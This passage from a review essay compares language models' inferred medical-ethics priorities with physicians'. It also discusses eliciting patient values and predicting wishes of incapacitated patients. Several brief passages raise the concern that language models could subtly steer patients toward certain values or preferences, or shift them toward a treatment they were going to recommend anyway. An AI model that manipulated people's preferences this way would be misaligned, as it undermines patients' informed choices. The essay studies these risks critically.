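For example, one case asks whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will. Holding him promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. If discharging him does the reverse, Δ is +2 for beneficence and nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy and justice. For a physician with invented weights of 0.5 for autonomy, 0.4 for beneficence, 0.2 for nonmaleficence and 0 for justice, the log-odds of holding the patient are 0.8 + 0.4 − 1.0 − 0 = 0.2, a probability of about 55%. If her weight for autonomy were 0.1, the probability would rise to about 73%.

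The researchers reversed this calculation to work out the weights from the decisions, then converted the weights into percentages that add up to 100. The invented physician's weights would be 46.5% for autonomy, 31.8% for beneficence, 14.8% for nonmaleficence and 6.9% for justice.

This is a weighted sum, like the penalty formula for surgery and monitoring, but it describes decisions somebody else has made. It assumes that a principle has the same weight in every case. A physician who always respects a dying patient's wishes but readily overrides a psychiatric patient's would appear to care moderately about autonomy, which is inaccurate in both situations. The tags are also crude, because an option that slightly limits a patient's freedom gets the same −1 as one that ties him to a bed.

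When eight physicians tagged the cases again, any two agreed only 59% of the time on average, mostly because they differed over whether a principle was involved at all. With the new tags, the top priority changed for six of the 12 models. But the same models were still closest to the physicians, and the same three were still furthest from them. So the study is better evidence of which models resemble physicians than of how any one model ranks the four principles.

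### How the models compare with physicians

These are the inferred priorities of some of the models and physicians:

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Physician with the highest weight on autonomy | 81.3% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Physician with the lowest weight on autonomy | 16.7% | 54.5% | 12.9% | 15.9% |
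| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

The models differ a lot, even though their developers may endorse much the same values. For example, Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models instructs them to weigh people's autonomy, protection from harm, individual wellbeing and equal treatment. Almost any row of the table is compatible with those values.

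Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were most like the physicians. Six others were no further from the physicians' pooled profile than 95% of the individual physicians were. The remaining four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, were further away, and each gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%. Chandak and colleagues conclude that most of the models fell within the range of their physician panel.

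That is true of the overall distance, but the models look worse on autonomy alone. All 12 gave it less weight than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less than any of the 25 physicians, even though the physicians disagreed a great deal about it.

The percentages make the gap look bigger than it is in practice. Suppose one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, the other does the reverse, and nothing else is at stake. When the percentages are converted back to the original weights, the formula predicts that physicians would side with autonomy about 56% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 22% of the time. Physicians therefore favor autonomy over beneficence by less than their percentages (43.7% and 28.6%) might suggest. But GPT-5.2 is still much less likely than a physician to support a patient who refuses a treatment that would help him.

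In July 2026 the researchers ran the same test on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave autonomy 12.0%, just inside the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases, so a patient who asked the same question before and after an update could have received different advice even though the medical evidence hadn't changed.

The 25 American physicians are an imperfect standard. They were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and can't represent the whole profession. Physicians elsewhere may put less weight on autonomy. In his Human Values Project, Isaac Kohane, one of the paper's authors, is comparing models' decisions with those of communities in several countries, according to Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*. Matching physicians would also not be enough, since their priorities can differ from their patients'.

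### The same answer ten times

The physicians were often divided. In a typical case they split about 18 to 7, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of the votes. The models mostly gave the same answer each time they were asked about a case. Among the ten models the researchers later retested, the typical one gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about 80% of the cases. The models' answers varied no more in cases that divided the physicians than in cases where most physicians agreed.

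Changing the wording had little effect on the models' answers. The researchers rewrote the sentences that expressed the values, changing 20% to 100% of the words but keeping the meaning, and tested three models on the new versions. On average, fewer than 9% of the answers differed from the model's usual one, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original text.

Chandak and colleagues regard this consistency as a failure of distributional pluralism, which means giving answers in the same proportions as a group of people, such as physicians. They grant that consistency may reassure an individual patient, but worry about its effect across many patients. Suppose physicians split 55 to 45 on a case. If 1,000 patients with that dilemma each saw a different physician, about 550 would hear one recommendation and 450 the other. If they all asked the same model, nearly all of them would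 probably hear the same one.

The worry is reasonable, but copying the physicians' proportions would be an odd solution. The parents of the premature baby would get one answer or the other by chance, and might get the opposite answer if they asked again an hour later. Physicians differ partly because they have different values, and there is no reason to base this baby's treatment on the values of a random physician. It would be more useful to tell the parents that physicians disagree about cases like theirs and explain why.

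The models' explanations mentioned 86% of the relevant principles on average, counting those on each side equally, before making a recommendation. Software counted the mentions, and two reviewers thought about 86% of its labels were justified. So patients usually saw some of the argument for the other option, though the explanations may have said more about the principles that supported the recommendation.

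A patient could also ask a second model. Chandak and colleagues compared models with physicians and found no significant difference in how much priorities varied within each group. But pairs of models made the same decision in 60% to 92% of cases, compared with 38% to 82% for pairs of physicians. Part of the reason may be that the researchers used each model's most common answer out of ten, which removes occasional slips, whereas each physician answered only once. Still, a second model is more likely to repeat the first one's recommendation than the variety in the models' priorities suggests.

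The researchers also discuss asking a jury of several models. Someone would have to choose the jurors and decide how to count their votes, and those decisions are value judgements too. A jury made up of the four models that gave autonomy the least weight would often agree, and patients might mistake their agreement for good evidence.

### High and low blood sugar

The 50 dilemmas range from genetics to organ transplants, so we can learn little from them about exactly how a model makes any one trade-off. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) studied the much narrower question of how well a person with type 1 diabetes is controlling their blood sugar.

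People with diabetes can wear a sensor that measures their glucose all day. One common summary of the readings is time in range, the share of the day when glucose is neither too high nor too low. It counts high and low glucose equally, although low glucose can make someone confused or unconscious within minutes, while high glucose mostly does its damage over years. The newer Glycemia Risk Index takes account of how clinicians rate the different ranges.

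Suppose Ann and Ben both have glucose levels in range for 80% of the day. For the rest of the day, Ann's glucose is slightly high and Ben's is slightly low. Their time in range is the same, but Ann scores better on a measure that gives more weight to lows than to highs.

The researchers gave five commercial language models summaries of invented patients, two at a time, and asked them to compare the patients' glucose control. The researchers used these comparisons to calculate a percentile rank for each patient, and checked the rankings against time in range and the Glycemia Risk Index. The newer models agreed more closely with the index than the older ones, which suggests the models were moving towards expert opinion.

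But when the researchers made small changes to the patients' figures, they found cases in which models weighed mild lows and mild highs differently from the index. A high overall correlation had hidden this because most comparisons don't depend on the exact weights. If one patient has less low glucose and less high glucose than another, any sensible weights produce the same ranking. Watson's agreement with doctors was similarly hard to interpret because much of it could have come from easy cases.

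The models were not necessarily wrong where they differed from the index. A bus driver may fear low glucose far more than high glucose, while someone with damaged eyes may fear high glucose more. An expert index gives one answer for both, and the percentile ranks share this limitation, as does any single score.

### Whether the patient's wishes change the advice

It matters more to a patient that a model considers his own values than that its default values resemble a physician's. The rewording experiment offers some evidence that models do consider them. Besides paraphrasing the cases, Chandak and colleagues reversed the values in them, for example by describing a patient who wanted one treatment as wanting the other. With the values reversed, the share of responses that differed from the model's usual answer rose to 23%, so the models were responding to more than the wording.

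The researchers describe this as a sharp response, but about three quarters of the answers stayed the same. That could be worrying if the patient's wish was what changed. But they reversed only one value at a time, and most cases involved three or four. If the parents of the premature baby changed their minds about treatment, the outlook for her brain would still be uncertain and the procedures would be just as painful.

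Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested the effect of patients' wishes more directly, to gather data for the kind of label that *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* proposes. Like nutrition labels on food, these "Values In the Model" labels would show, for example, whether a system tends to recommend aggressive or conservative treatment, and whether it favours the patient's interests or someone else's budget. The NEJM AI paper gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital to bring in fees recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting. Both recommendations are medically defensible, so neither the man nor his doctor would notice the difference in values from the advice alone.

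Basu used two cases based on the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu gave each case one of 12 statements about what the patient wanted, such as caring more about quality of life than length of life, or having no preference. Four models then recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

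| | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a preference | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the ratings moved by only about half a point to one point on a scale whose ends are four points apart. Basu also describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible change, but it is about 13% to 27%, as the paper's own index shows. Basu concludes that a model's claim to have considered the patient's values may hide how little its recommendation changed.

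That is a useful warning, but the study can't show that the changes were too small, because Basu didn't ask any clinicians how far the advice *should* change. If someone with chest discomfort says that he prefers natural remedies, a good doctor may talk to him differently and still order the same heart test. Even a perfectly responsive model couldn't always make the largest possible change, because a rating that starts at 2 can only go up by three points or down by one. The models also rated their own recommendations, and Basu ran each combination only once. Basu presents the study as a pilot. With one case per field, its results can't establish whether GPT-5.2 recommends more aggressive care for heart problems than for cancer in general or was responding to something particular in the heart case.

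Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to give more weight to the patient's values. Making it score each treatment on several criteria, or state its default values before and after reading the patient's preference, each raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5% on the heart case, though this could easily be chance. Making it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average change, so in this small test, listing the values didn't seem to make the model act on them more.

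Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlikely Storyteller*, looked at how often medical advice takes patients' preferences into account. They compared doctors' replies in 1,000 online consultations from a Chinese website, dated 2016 to 2020, with two sets of replies from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. For one set, the researchers gave the model only the patient's question. For the other, they added a short prompt asking for storytelling, empathy, personal detail and clear explanations. An AI system labelled all the replies, and a human expert corrected the labels.

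The doctors considered the patient's preferences in 15.0% of their replies and the model did so in 20.6%. With the extra prompt, the model's figure rose to 54.2%. The doctors were probably short of time, since the researchers note that a typical outpatient neurology visit in China lasts barely three minutes. The model had no time limit, so it is more surprising that it did only slightly better without the extra prompt. All of its replies without that prompt presented the problem from the patient's point of view, but about four in five didn't consider his preferences.

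The extra prompt made a big difference, which suggests that a hospital or company could get a model to bring up preferences fairly easily. But the study measured what the replies contained, and Basu's results show why that isn't enough. A model could tell the man with prostate cancer that it understands his dread of leakage, describe what he might prefer, and still recommend surgery to nearly every patient.

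Such a reply might also change what he wants. Basu cites a warning by Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models could subtly steer patients towards certain values while the patients are still forming their own. No patient in any of these studies acted on the advice, so the studies don't show how often this happens.

### What a forced choice leaves out

If one of the 25 physicians chooses to keep the premature baby on the ventilator, her survey answer doesn't show how she compared the two options. She may think this one is clearly better, or she may think they are exactly equal and have picked one because the survey required it. She may be unsure how disabled the child will be, or she may find that neither option would be better even if she knew. Kangyu Wang made a similar point about inferring what people value from a single choice.

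Adding more physicians doesn't solve this. If they split 13 to 12, 13 may firmly believe in continuing and 12 in stopping, in which case none of them faces a hard choice. Or all 25 may have found that neither option is better and picked one anyway. A patient would want to know which it is, because in the first case he could look for a physician who shares his values, but in the second no physician could tell him which option was better.

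A model could give the same answer ten times even if it treated the two options as on a par. Breaking ties at random would produce mixed answers, but the model might break them the same way every time, perhaps because its training made it lean slightly towards treatment. The order of the options could also have this effect, because the researchers shuffled it for each physician but fixed it for the models when they wrote each case. A model that tended to pick the first option in close cases would therefore have given the same answer ten times. People can also choose consistently without thinking one option better, as when a diner who finds pie and sorbet on a par orders the pie every week out of habit.

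Chandak and colleagues checked whether the models were consistent only because they had to choose. They removed the instruction to choose and retested ten of the models. About 99% of the responses to the 50 dilemmas still recommended one of the two options. Apparently these models seldom withhold a verdict on a medical dilemma when given two options, even if they are free to.

That doesn't show how firm the verdicts were. A second model read each response and recorded which option it recommended. The researchers instructed this model to count tentative proposals as choices, and to record a refusal only if the response avoided a final recommendation. So a response that called the decision extremely close and leaned slightly towards the ventilator would count the same as one that called the ventilator plainly right, though the difference would matter a great deal to the baby's parents. The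 researchers have published the responses, so somebody could count how many were tentative.

A better experiment would adapt the small-improvement test. Researchers could start with a case in which a model's answers are evenly divided and make one option slightly better, for instance by reducing the number of painful procedures the baby needs on the ventilator. If the model had been treating the options as equal, nearly all its answers should now favour the ventilator. If the answers stayed divided, the model probably hadn't been treating the options as equal. The rewording experiment was similar, but its changes either kept the meaning the same or reversed a value completely.

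Even this wouldn't distinguish a hard choice from ignorance. A model's answers could stay divided because nothing in its training makes one option better, or because it can't detect such a small improvement. Researchers could check that the model reliably prefers the improved ventilator treatment to the original. But an epistemicist would reply, as with the desserts, that comparing the treatment with comfort care is much harder.

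## Finding out what the patient values

A language model's own priorities matter less if it has good information about the patient's. That information can be hard to get even from a patient who can answer questions. When the patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, someone has to guess what their priorities would be.

### Measuring how bad leakage is

Researchers often score a state of health on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Two common ways of finding a patient's score are the standard gamble and time trade-off.

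In the standard gamble, the patient imagines he will have a condition for the rest of his life unless he takes a treatment that either cures him completely or kills him at once. An interviewer varies the risk of death until the patient is indifferent between taking the treatment and living with the condition. If the man with prostate cancer is indifferent when the risk is 5%, life with leakage is worth as much to him as a 95% chance of full health, so it scores 0.95. The method comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, which implies that anyone whose preferences meet its axioms has such a point of indifference.

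Time trade-off uses years instead of risks. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with leakage. If the man says nine, leakage scores 9/10, or 0.9.

The two methods can disagree about the same person. Here are some invented answers:

| | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Accepts a 5% risk of death: 0.95 | Gives up 1 year in 10: 0.90 |
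| Metastases | Accepts a 20% risk of death: 0.80 | Gives up 2 years in 10: 0.80 |
| How many times worse metastases are | 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 | 0.20 / 0.10 = 2 |

If both conditions last equally long, the bottom row gives the weight w in the penalty formula for surgery and monitoring. The recommendation changed at a weight of about 2.8, so this man's standard gamble answers would lead to a recommendation of surgery, and his time trade-off answers to one of monitoring. He didn't necessarily make a mistake in either interview. Perhaps the thought of dying tomorrow frightens him, so he will risk very little to get rid of leakage, but he would willingly give up a year at the end of his life. His standard gamble answers reflect his attitude to risk as well as to leakage, while his time trade-off answers also reflect how much he cares about his last years.

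Both methods also assume that he is indifferent at exactly one point. Suppose he would take the gamble at a 3% risk of death and refuse it at 10%, but can't say which he prefers in between. Lowering the risk from 8% to 5% clearly improves the gamble, so if he still finds neither option better, he wasn't indifferent at 8%. The standard gamble therefore contains a small-improvement test, but interviewers usually lose the result by recording a single number. If they recorded the whole range, they would find that leakage lowers his utility by between 0.03 and 0.10. If metastases lower it by 0.20, his weight would be anywhere from 2 to about 6.7, and a recommender could show him that each treatment is best for some weights in that range.

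Outside research, patients are more likely to come across a decision aid, and many of these include exercises in which patients rate how much each result matters to them. Auf, Nygren and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Professionals’ perspectives on AI-driven decision support in young adult mental health*, cite research suggesting that aids in which people state their goals and consider alternatives can help bring their preferences into the decision. The Swedish professionals they interviewed thought AI could also help clarify patients' values. But some worried that it would misread people, and one nurse pointed out that patients who write about their symptoms often only hint at the worst of them.

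A doctor can ask about values without using a scale. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* (Macri and Roberts, 2023) describes a conversation in which the clinician makes sure that the patient understands his illness, then asks what matters most to him and why. They then go through the options and discuss how each fits what he has said. Asking about values first helps because a man who has already heard his surgeon recommend an operation may describe his values in a way that supports it. The drawback is that a patient asked this early may not know how he feels about leakage until he learns that it is a possible result.

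### A recommender that uses the answers

McDougall's value-flexible system needs a way to turn answers like these into a ranking. Liu and Xiao (2023) published one design, for breast cancer, in *Toward a Value-Based Therapy Recommendation Model*. They listed 29 values that a patient might have, grouped under activities, abilities, possessions, principles, emotions and relationships. They searched for papers that mentioned breast cancer and any of these values and found 2,487, of which 341 also mentioned a treatment from the British clinical guidelines. From these papers, they extracted arguments for or against each treatment by hand. For example, hormone-blocking therapy often lasts for years, so a patient who cares a lot about the length of treatment may have a reason to prefer chemotherapy.

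The system works roughly as follows:

1. It starts with preset weights for the patient's values, based on her occupation, because most patients want a treatment that doesn't disrupt their work.
2. An interview collects her symptoms and what she cares about.
3. She sees the resulting profile and can correct it. The system records her corrections and uses them to adjust its presets.
4. Her symptoms activate arguments from the guidelines, and her values activate arguments from the 341 papers. Each argument adds to a treatment's score or subtracts from it.
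5. The system ranks the treatments, and the people making the decision can change how much the two kinds of argument count.

The last step can change which treatment ranks first. Suppose hormone therapy scores 8 on the clinical arguments and 3 on the patient's values, while chemotherapy scores 6 and 7 (invented figures). If the clinical arguments count for 80% of the total, hormone therapy wins by 7.0 to 6.2. If they count for half, chemotherapy wins by 6.5 to 5.5. Whoever controls this weighting decides how far the patient's values can change the ranking, so a doctor who leaves it at 80% could collect all the patient's answers and still give her the treatment she would have got without them.

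Weighing "clinical" arguments against "value" arguments is also odd, because a treatment gets a good clinical score for preventing recurrence or prolonging life, and patients value those things too. It would make more sense to give the patient the expected results of each treatment and let her values determine how much each result, including survival, counts.

Many patients face a series of decisions. The man on monitoring, for example, has to decide again whenever his PSA rises. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) builds patients' preferences into dynamic treatment regimes, which are rules for making such a series of decisions. It uses backward induction, working out the best final decision first and then the best earlier one, given what will follow. Applied to prostate cancer, this would mean deciding what the man should do about a rising PSA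 at 67 before recommending anything at 62. Such a plan depends on his wanting the same things at 67 as he does now.

### Preferences that form during the interview

In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a small prize, and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price both. This is probably because people look mainly at the chance of winning when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they name a price. If they had simply been reporting a preference they already had, both methods should have put the same bet first.

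Lichtenstein, Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of similar evidence. People like a treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the figures are equivalent. They also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak or uncertain beforehand, as it is for many people facing a hard choice.

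The results of ProtecT show how easily this could happen to the man with prostate cancer. His doctor could tell him that 97.8% of men assigned to surgery and 96.9% of men assigned to monitoring had not died of prostate cancer after 15 years, which makes the options sound nearly the same. She could also tell him that the death rate was about 40% higher under monitoring. Both statements are correct, but he wouldn't learn from either that the difference could be due to chance. If he hadn't thought about it before, whichever he hears first may determine how much he worries about the cancer.

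A system that treats his answer as a fixed input cannot allow for this. The person who designs the questionnaire can then influence the treatment as much as the engineer who picks the weight, probably without noticing. In Liu and Xiao's design, the effect could also reinforce itself. A teacher with no firm priorities sees a profile based on what teachers usually want and accepts it because it looks reasonable. If the system counts her acceptance as evidence that the profile was right, the next teacher will see much the same one.

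Constructed preferences also make such systems harder to test. A recommender could score highly on Debrabander and Mertes's measure, the share of patients whose treatment fits their values, by shifting those values towards the treatment it was going to recommend anyway.

One reply is that good deliberation is *supposed* to form preferences. The definition of shared decision-making that Auf and colleagues use includes helping patients reach informed preferences, which implies that patients may not have them at the start. A man who has never leaked urine has no existing opinion about it for an interviewer to discover. If he talks to a few men who wear pads and finds he dreads leaking less, his new view deserves more trust than his first reaction.

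The reply is right that a preference isn't worthless just because a conversation produced it. But some influences are better than others, and a patient can often recognise which. He would probably be glad to learn that talking to other patients had changed his mind, but annoyed if the order of the questions had. A system that receives only the number 0.95 can't distinguish between these two influences.

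Kanwal and Tran want developers to control how an AI system changes people's preferences. They would allow changes that people endorse on reflection and that rest on good information, and limit manipulation. This seems better than ignoring the effect, although somebody still has to judge which changes are good. If a hospital's program leaves patients less worried about leakage, the hospital and a patient who regrets his operation may disagree about whether the change was informed acceptance or persuasion.

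A simpler precaution is to ask the man in more than one way. The program could show him death rates as well as survival rates, use both the standard gamble and time trade-off, and ask again a week later. If the recommendation stays the same, it matters little that he formed his preference while answering. If it keeps changing, he may need more time, or he may be facing a hard choice, in which case two equally careful conversations could leave him with different preferences.

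Trials of AI advice don't yet separate good influence from bad. In the preprint *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial among people with advanced cancer in an emergency department. They conclude that a language model's advice was non-inferior to clinicians' advice in influencing what patients wanted, meaning it was not worse by more than a set margin. They also credit the model with higher patient satisfaction, but their results show no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.578).

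The larger problem is that influencing patients' decisions isn't a benefit in itself. Advice that pushed every patient towards refusing resuscitation would be very influential. To show that the advice helped, a trial would need to find out whether patients understood their prospects better and still held the same view a few days later. This is difficult with people who are so ill.

### Patients who can't answer

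Suppose the man chooses monitoring and has a severe stroke ten years later. He can't communicate, and his doctors want to know whether to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if his heart stops. He might have left an advance directive, a document that states which treatments he would want. But most people don't write one, according to the review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and the directives that exist often don't cover the situation that arises.

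The decision then usually falls to a relative, in this case his wife. In many countries she must use substituted judgment, which means making the decision he would have made, even if she thinks another would be better. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into the factual question of what he would have decided in these circumstances if he had been able to, and the moral claim that this is the right thing to do.

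Relatives are often wrong about what treatment a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and their surrogates tried to predict their answers. Across 151 situations and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

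David Wendler, a bioethicist who worked on the review, wrote in an article for clinicians, *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, that surrogates had the most trouble when the patient's mental state had changed radically. But the patients themselves were unsure what they would want if, say, they had Alzheimer's disease, so some of the surrogates' errors may be failures to guess an answer that the patient didn't really have.

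### Predicting from a population or from a person

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) began the discussion that led to the patient preference predictor, which Wendler and Annette Rid formally proposed in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their plan. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which preferences. When the man has his stroke, the model might estimate that 60% of married, retired men of his age and religion would want CPR.

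Critics objected that this reveals nothing about his own reasons. In 2024 a group led by the bioethicist Brian Earp, and including Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalised version, a language model further trained on material by or about the patient, such as his emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to the critics and say that they have not yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype.

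Their proposal raises privacy concerns, which a hospital could reduce by running the model on its own computers and getting the patient's permission while he is well. It also depends on what the material shows, and several critics point out that people present a flattering version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues answer that people do this in conversations about advance directives too, for instance by playing up religious or family values.

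The model may also fall back on the most common view in its original training data when it has little information about the patient. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox raised this objection, and Earp's group regard it as a technical problem that depends on how strongly the additional training changes the model. They may be right, but the man's wife would find the failure hard to spot, because a fluent explanation in her husband's style could reflect either his emails or what people generally say.

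### How accurate the predictors are

Starke then helped build the first working predictor based on machine learning. For *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), his team used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want CPR. One model used only demographic data, another used information hospitals are likely to have on file, and a third added details about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

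That is slightly higher than the 68% for relatives, but the two figures come from different people answering different questions. A model's accuracy also depends on how easy the answers are to guess. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences to be resuscitated* reports that 65.2% of another Swiss sample, from the same survey programme, wanted CPR. Always predicting "yes" would have been correct for 652 of every 1,000 people in that sample. If the proportion was similar in Starke's sample, the best model would have been correct for roughly 54 more per 1,000.

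Overall accuracy doesn't show which patients' wishes are predicted correctly. The rule that always predicts "yes" is wrong about everyone who would refuse CPR. Hospitals normally attempt CPR unless there is an instruction not to, so these patients most need an accurate prediction. A useful test would report accuracy for them separately. The claim in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that surrogates do no better than chance is also hard to interpret, because 68% accuracy is better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question but might not be better than always giving the most common answer.

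Tests of language models have produced similar figures. Several use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between pairs of hypothetical treatments. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir describe one with 50 simulated cancer patients, modelled on the choices of real ones. Each answered 48 questions about treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. GPT-4 was given some of a patient's answers and had to predict the others.

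Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time in experiments of this type. With five sample answers, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. It reached 64% with ten and then levelled off. The model also did better when the treatments differed more noticeably.

Cheng considers this comparable to the accuracy of human surrogates, but the test was easier in one way. GPT-4 saw answers to questions of exactly the same kind, while a wife has to predict what her husband would want in a situation he may never have considered. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a follow-up that uses decisions about accepting a kidney, points out that the earlier accuracy of about 70% came from data in which patients' preferences were much alike, so a model could do well by learning what the average patient wants. Such a model would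 be a population predictor, even if its prompt contained one person's answers.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives more reason to doubt that a model can be personalised through its prompt. The researchers showed language models 20 of a person's judgements about which patient should receive a kidney, then asked them to predict that person's other judgements. The examples helped little or not at all, although a small neural network trained on the same 20 judgements was right 82% of the time. So the examples contained enough information about the person, but the language models didn't use it. Earp's group propose additional training instead of examples in a prompt, and this may work better. They cite a study in which a language model used interviews with people to predict their attitudes almost as consistently as they repeated their own answers two weeks later.

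No predictor can be right all the time, partly because people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes stayed stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. Nobody can check a prediction about the man after his stroke, either. If his doctors withhold CPR and he dies, he can't tell them whether they were right, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed what he wants. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are about to lose that ability, and comparing the results with relatives' predictions for the same people.

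Even a perfect prediction of someone's survey answers might not be a good guide to treatment. In the Swiss sample where 65.2% wanted CPR, only 9.3% correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old was to survive it outside hospital, and those who overestimated the odds were more likely to want it. A model trained on these answers would learn people's mistakes along with their values. It could also learn preferences shaped by mistrust. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation, due partly to cultural differences and partly to historical mistrust of medicine. A model may accurately predict what a Black patient would choose, but he could have chosen differently if he trusted his doctors.

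### A correct prediction is not a decision

The most common objection to these predictors would apply even if they were never wrong. *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), a post on BMJ's medical ethics blog, argues that respecting someone's autonomy means more than giving him the "right" treatment. This is easiest to see while the man is still well. If a program correctly predicted that he would choose monitoring, and his doctors put him on it without asking, he would get the treatment he wanted but would have good reason to be angry that they had made his decision for him.

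After the stroke, though, he can't make a decision, so the doctors can't take one away from him. His wife can't make his decision either. As Earp and colleagues point out, she has to predict it from memories of conversations and of how he lived. If a computer's correct prediction isn't his choice, neither is his wife's. The objection shows that something is lost when a patient can't speak, but not that relatives preserve it.

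There may be other reasons to prefer his wife. She can explain why she thinks he would refuse CPR, and the doctors can question her. She also has to live with the result. He may also have wanted her to decide, even if he knew she might guess wrong. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2006 that researchers should study whether relying on family has benefits apart from accuracy. If it does, a predictor should advise relatives rather than replace them. Earp's group expect hospitals to use their predictor this way in most cases. But for a patient with no relatives or close friends, a prediction may be the only information about his wishes.

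The BMJ post still defends predictors, but on other grounds, such as honouring the patient's identity and easing the burden on relatives, who often find these decisions very distressing. That seems more honest than claiming that the computer has exercised his autonomy for him. A prediction might make his wife feel less alone with the decision if it agreed with her, but if it contradicted her, she would have one more thing to agonise over.

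*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes a more practical objection to the personalised version. If there is good evidence of what the patient wanted, people can act on it without a predictor, and if there isn't, the predictor has little to base a prediction on. In an example from Earp and colleagues, their system might explain its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. His family would hardly need the prediction once they had read the email.

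But someone had to find the email, and a family at a bedside won't read thirty years of correspondence. A program that searched it and presented the relevant passages would be valuable even if it predicted nothing. The dilemma also leaves out cases in which many weak hints add up. A man may never have mentioned CPR but may have written for years about hospitals, independence and his father's last illness. A model might combine these hints better than a tired relative could, though only testing can show whether it does.

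The best way to meet the objection about autonomy may be to use the predictor earlier. Earp and colleagues report Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that it could draft an advance directive while the patient can still read and correct it. Once he has approved the draft, it records his decision rather than a prediction. As with Liu and Xiao's profiles, the danger is that someone with no firm view may sign whatever the form already contains. It would help to leave the answers blank until he has tried to answer the questions himself, and then show him where the prediction differs.

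*Patient preference predictors revisited*, published 18 years after these predictors were first proposed, found none in clinical use. It attributes this mainly to poor design, since the models ignore the hospital setting, the patient's relationships and how quickly things change in intensive care.

### When the patient would have found the choice hard

Using either kind of predictor means assuming there is something the patient would have chosen. For a hard choice, that assumption may be false or at least misleading. The man might have gone back and forth over CPR, found neither answer better, and eventually picked one because he had to.

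A single percentage can't show this. Here are two invented patients for whom a predictor might report the same result:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he would clearly want CPR | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that he would clearly refuse it | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that he would find neither better | 0% | 40% |
| Prediction if he had to choose | 60% want CPR | 60% want CPR |

The last row assumes that people who find neither option better will split evenly between them when they have to pick. Patient A definitely has a preference, but the model can't predict which, so it would be worth searching his emails or phoning an old friend. There is a good chance that patient B never had a preference, in which case the search would turn up nothing.

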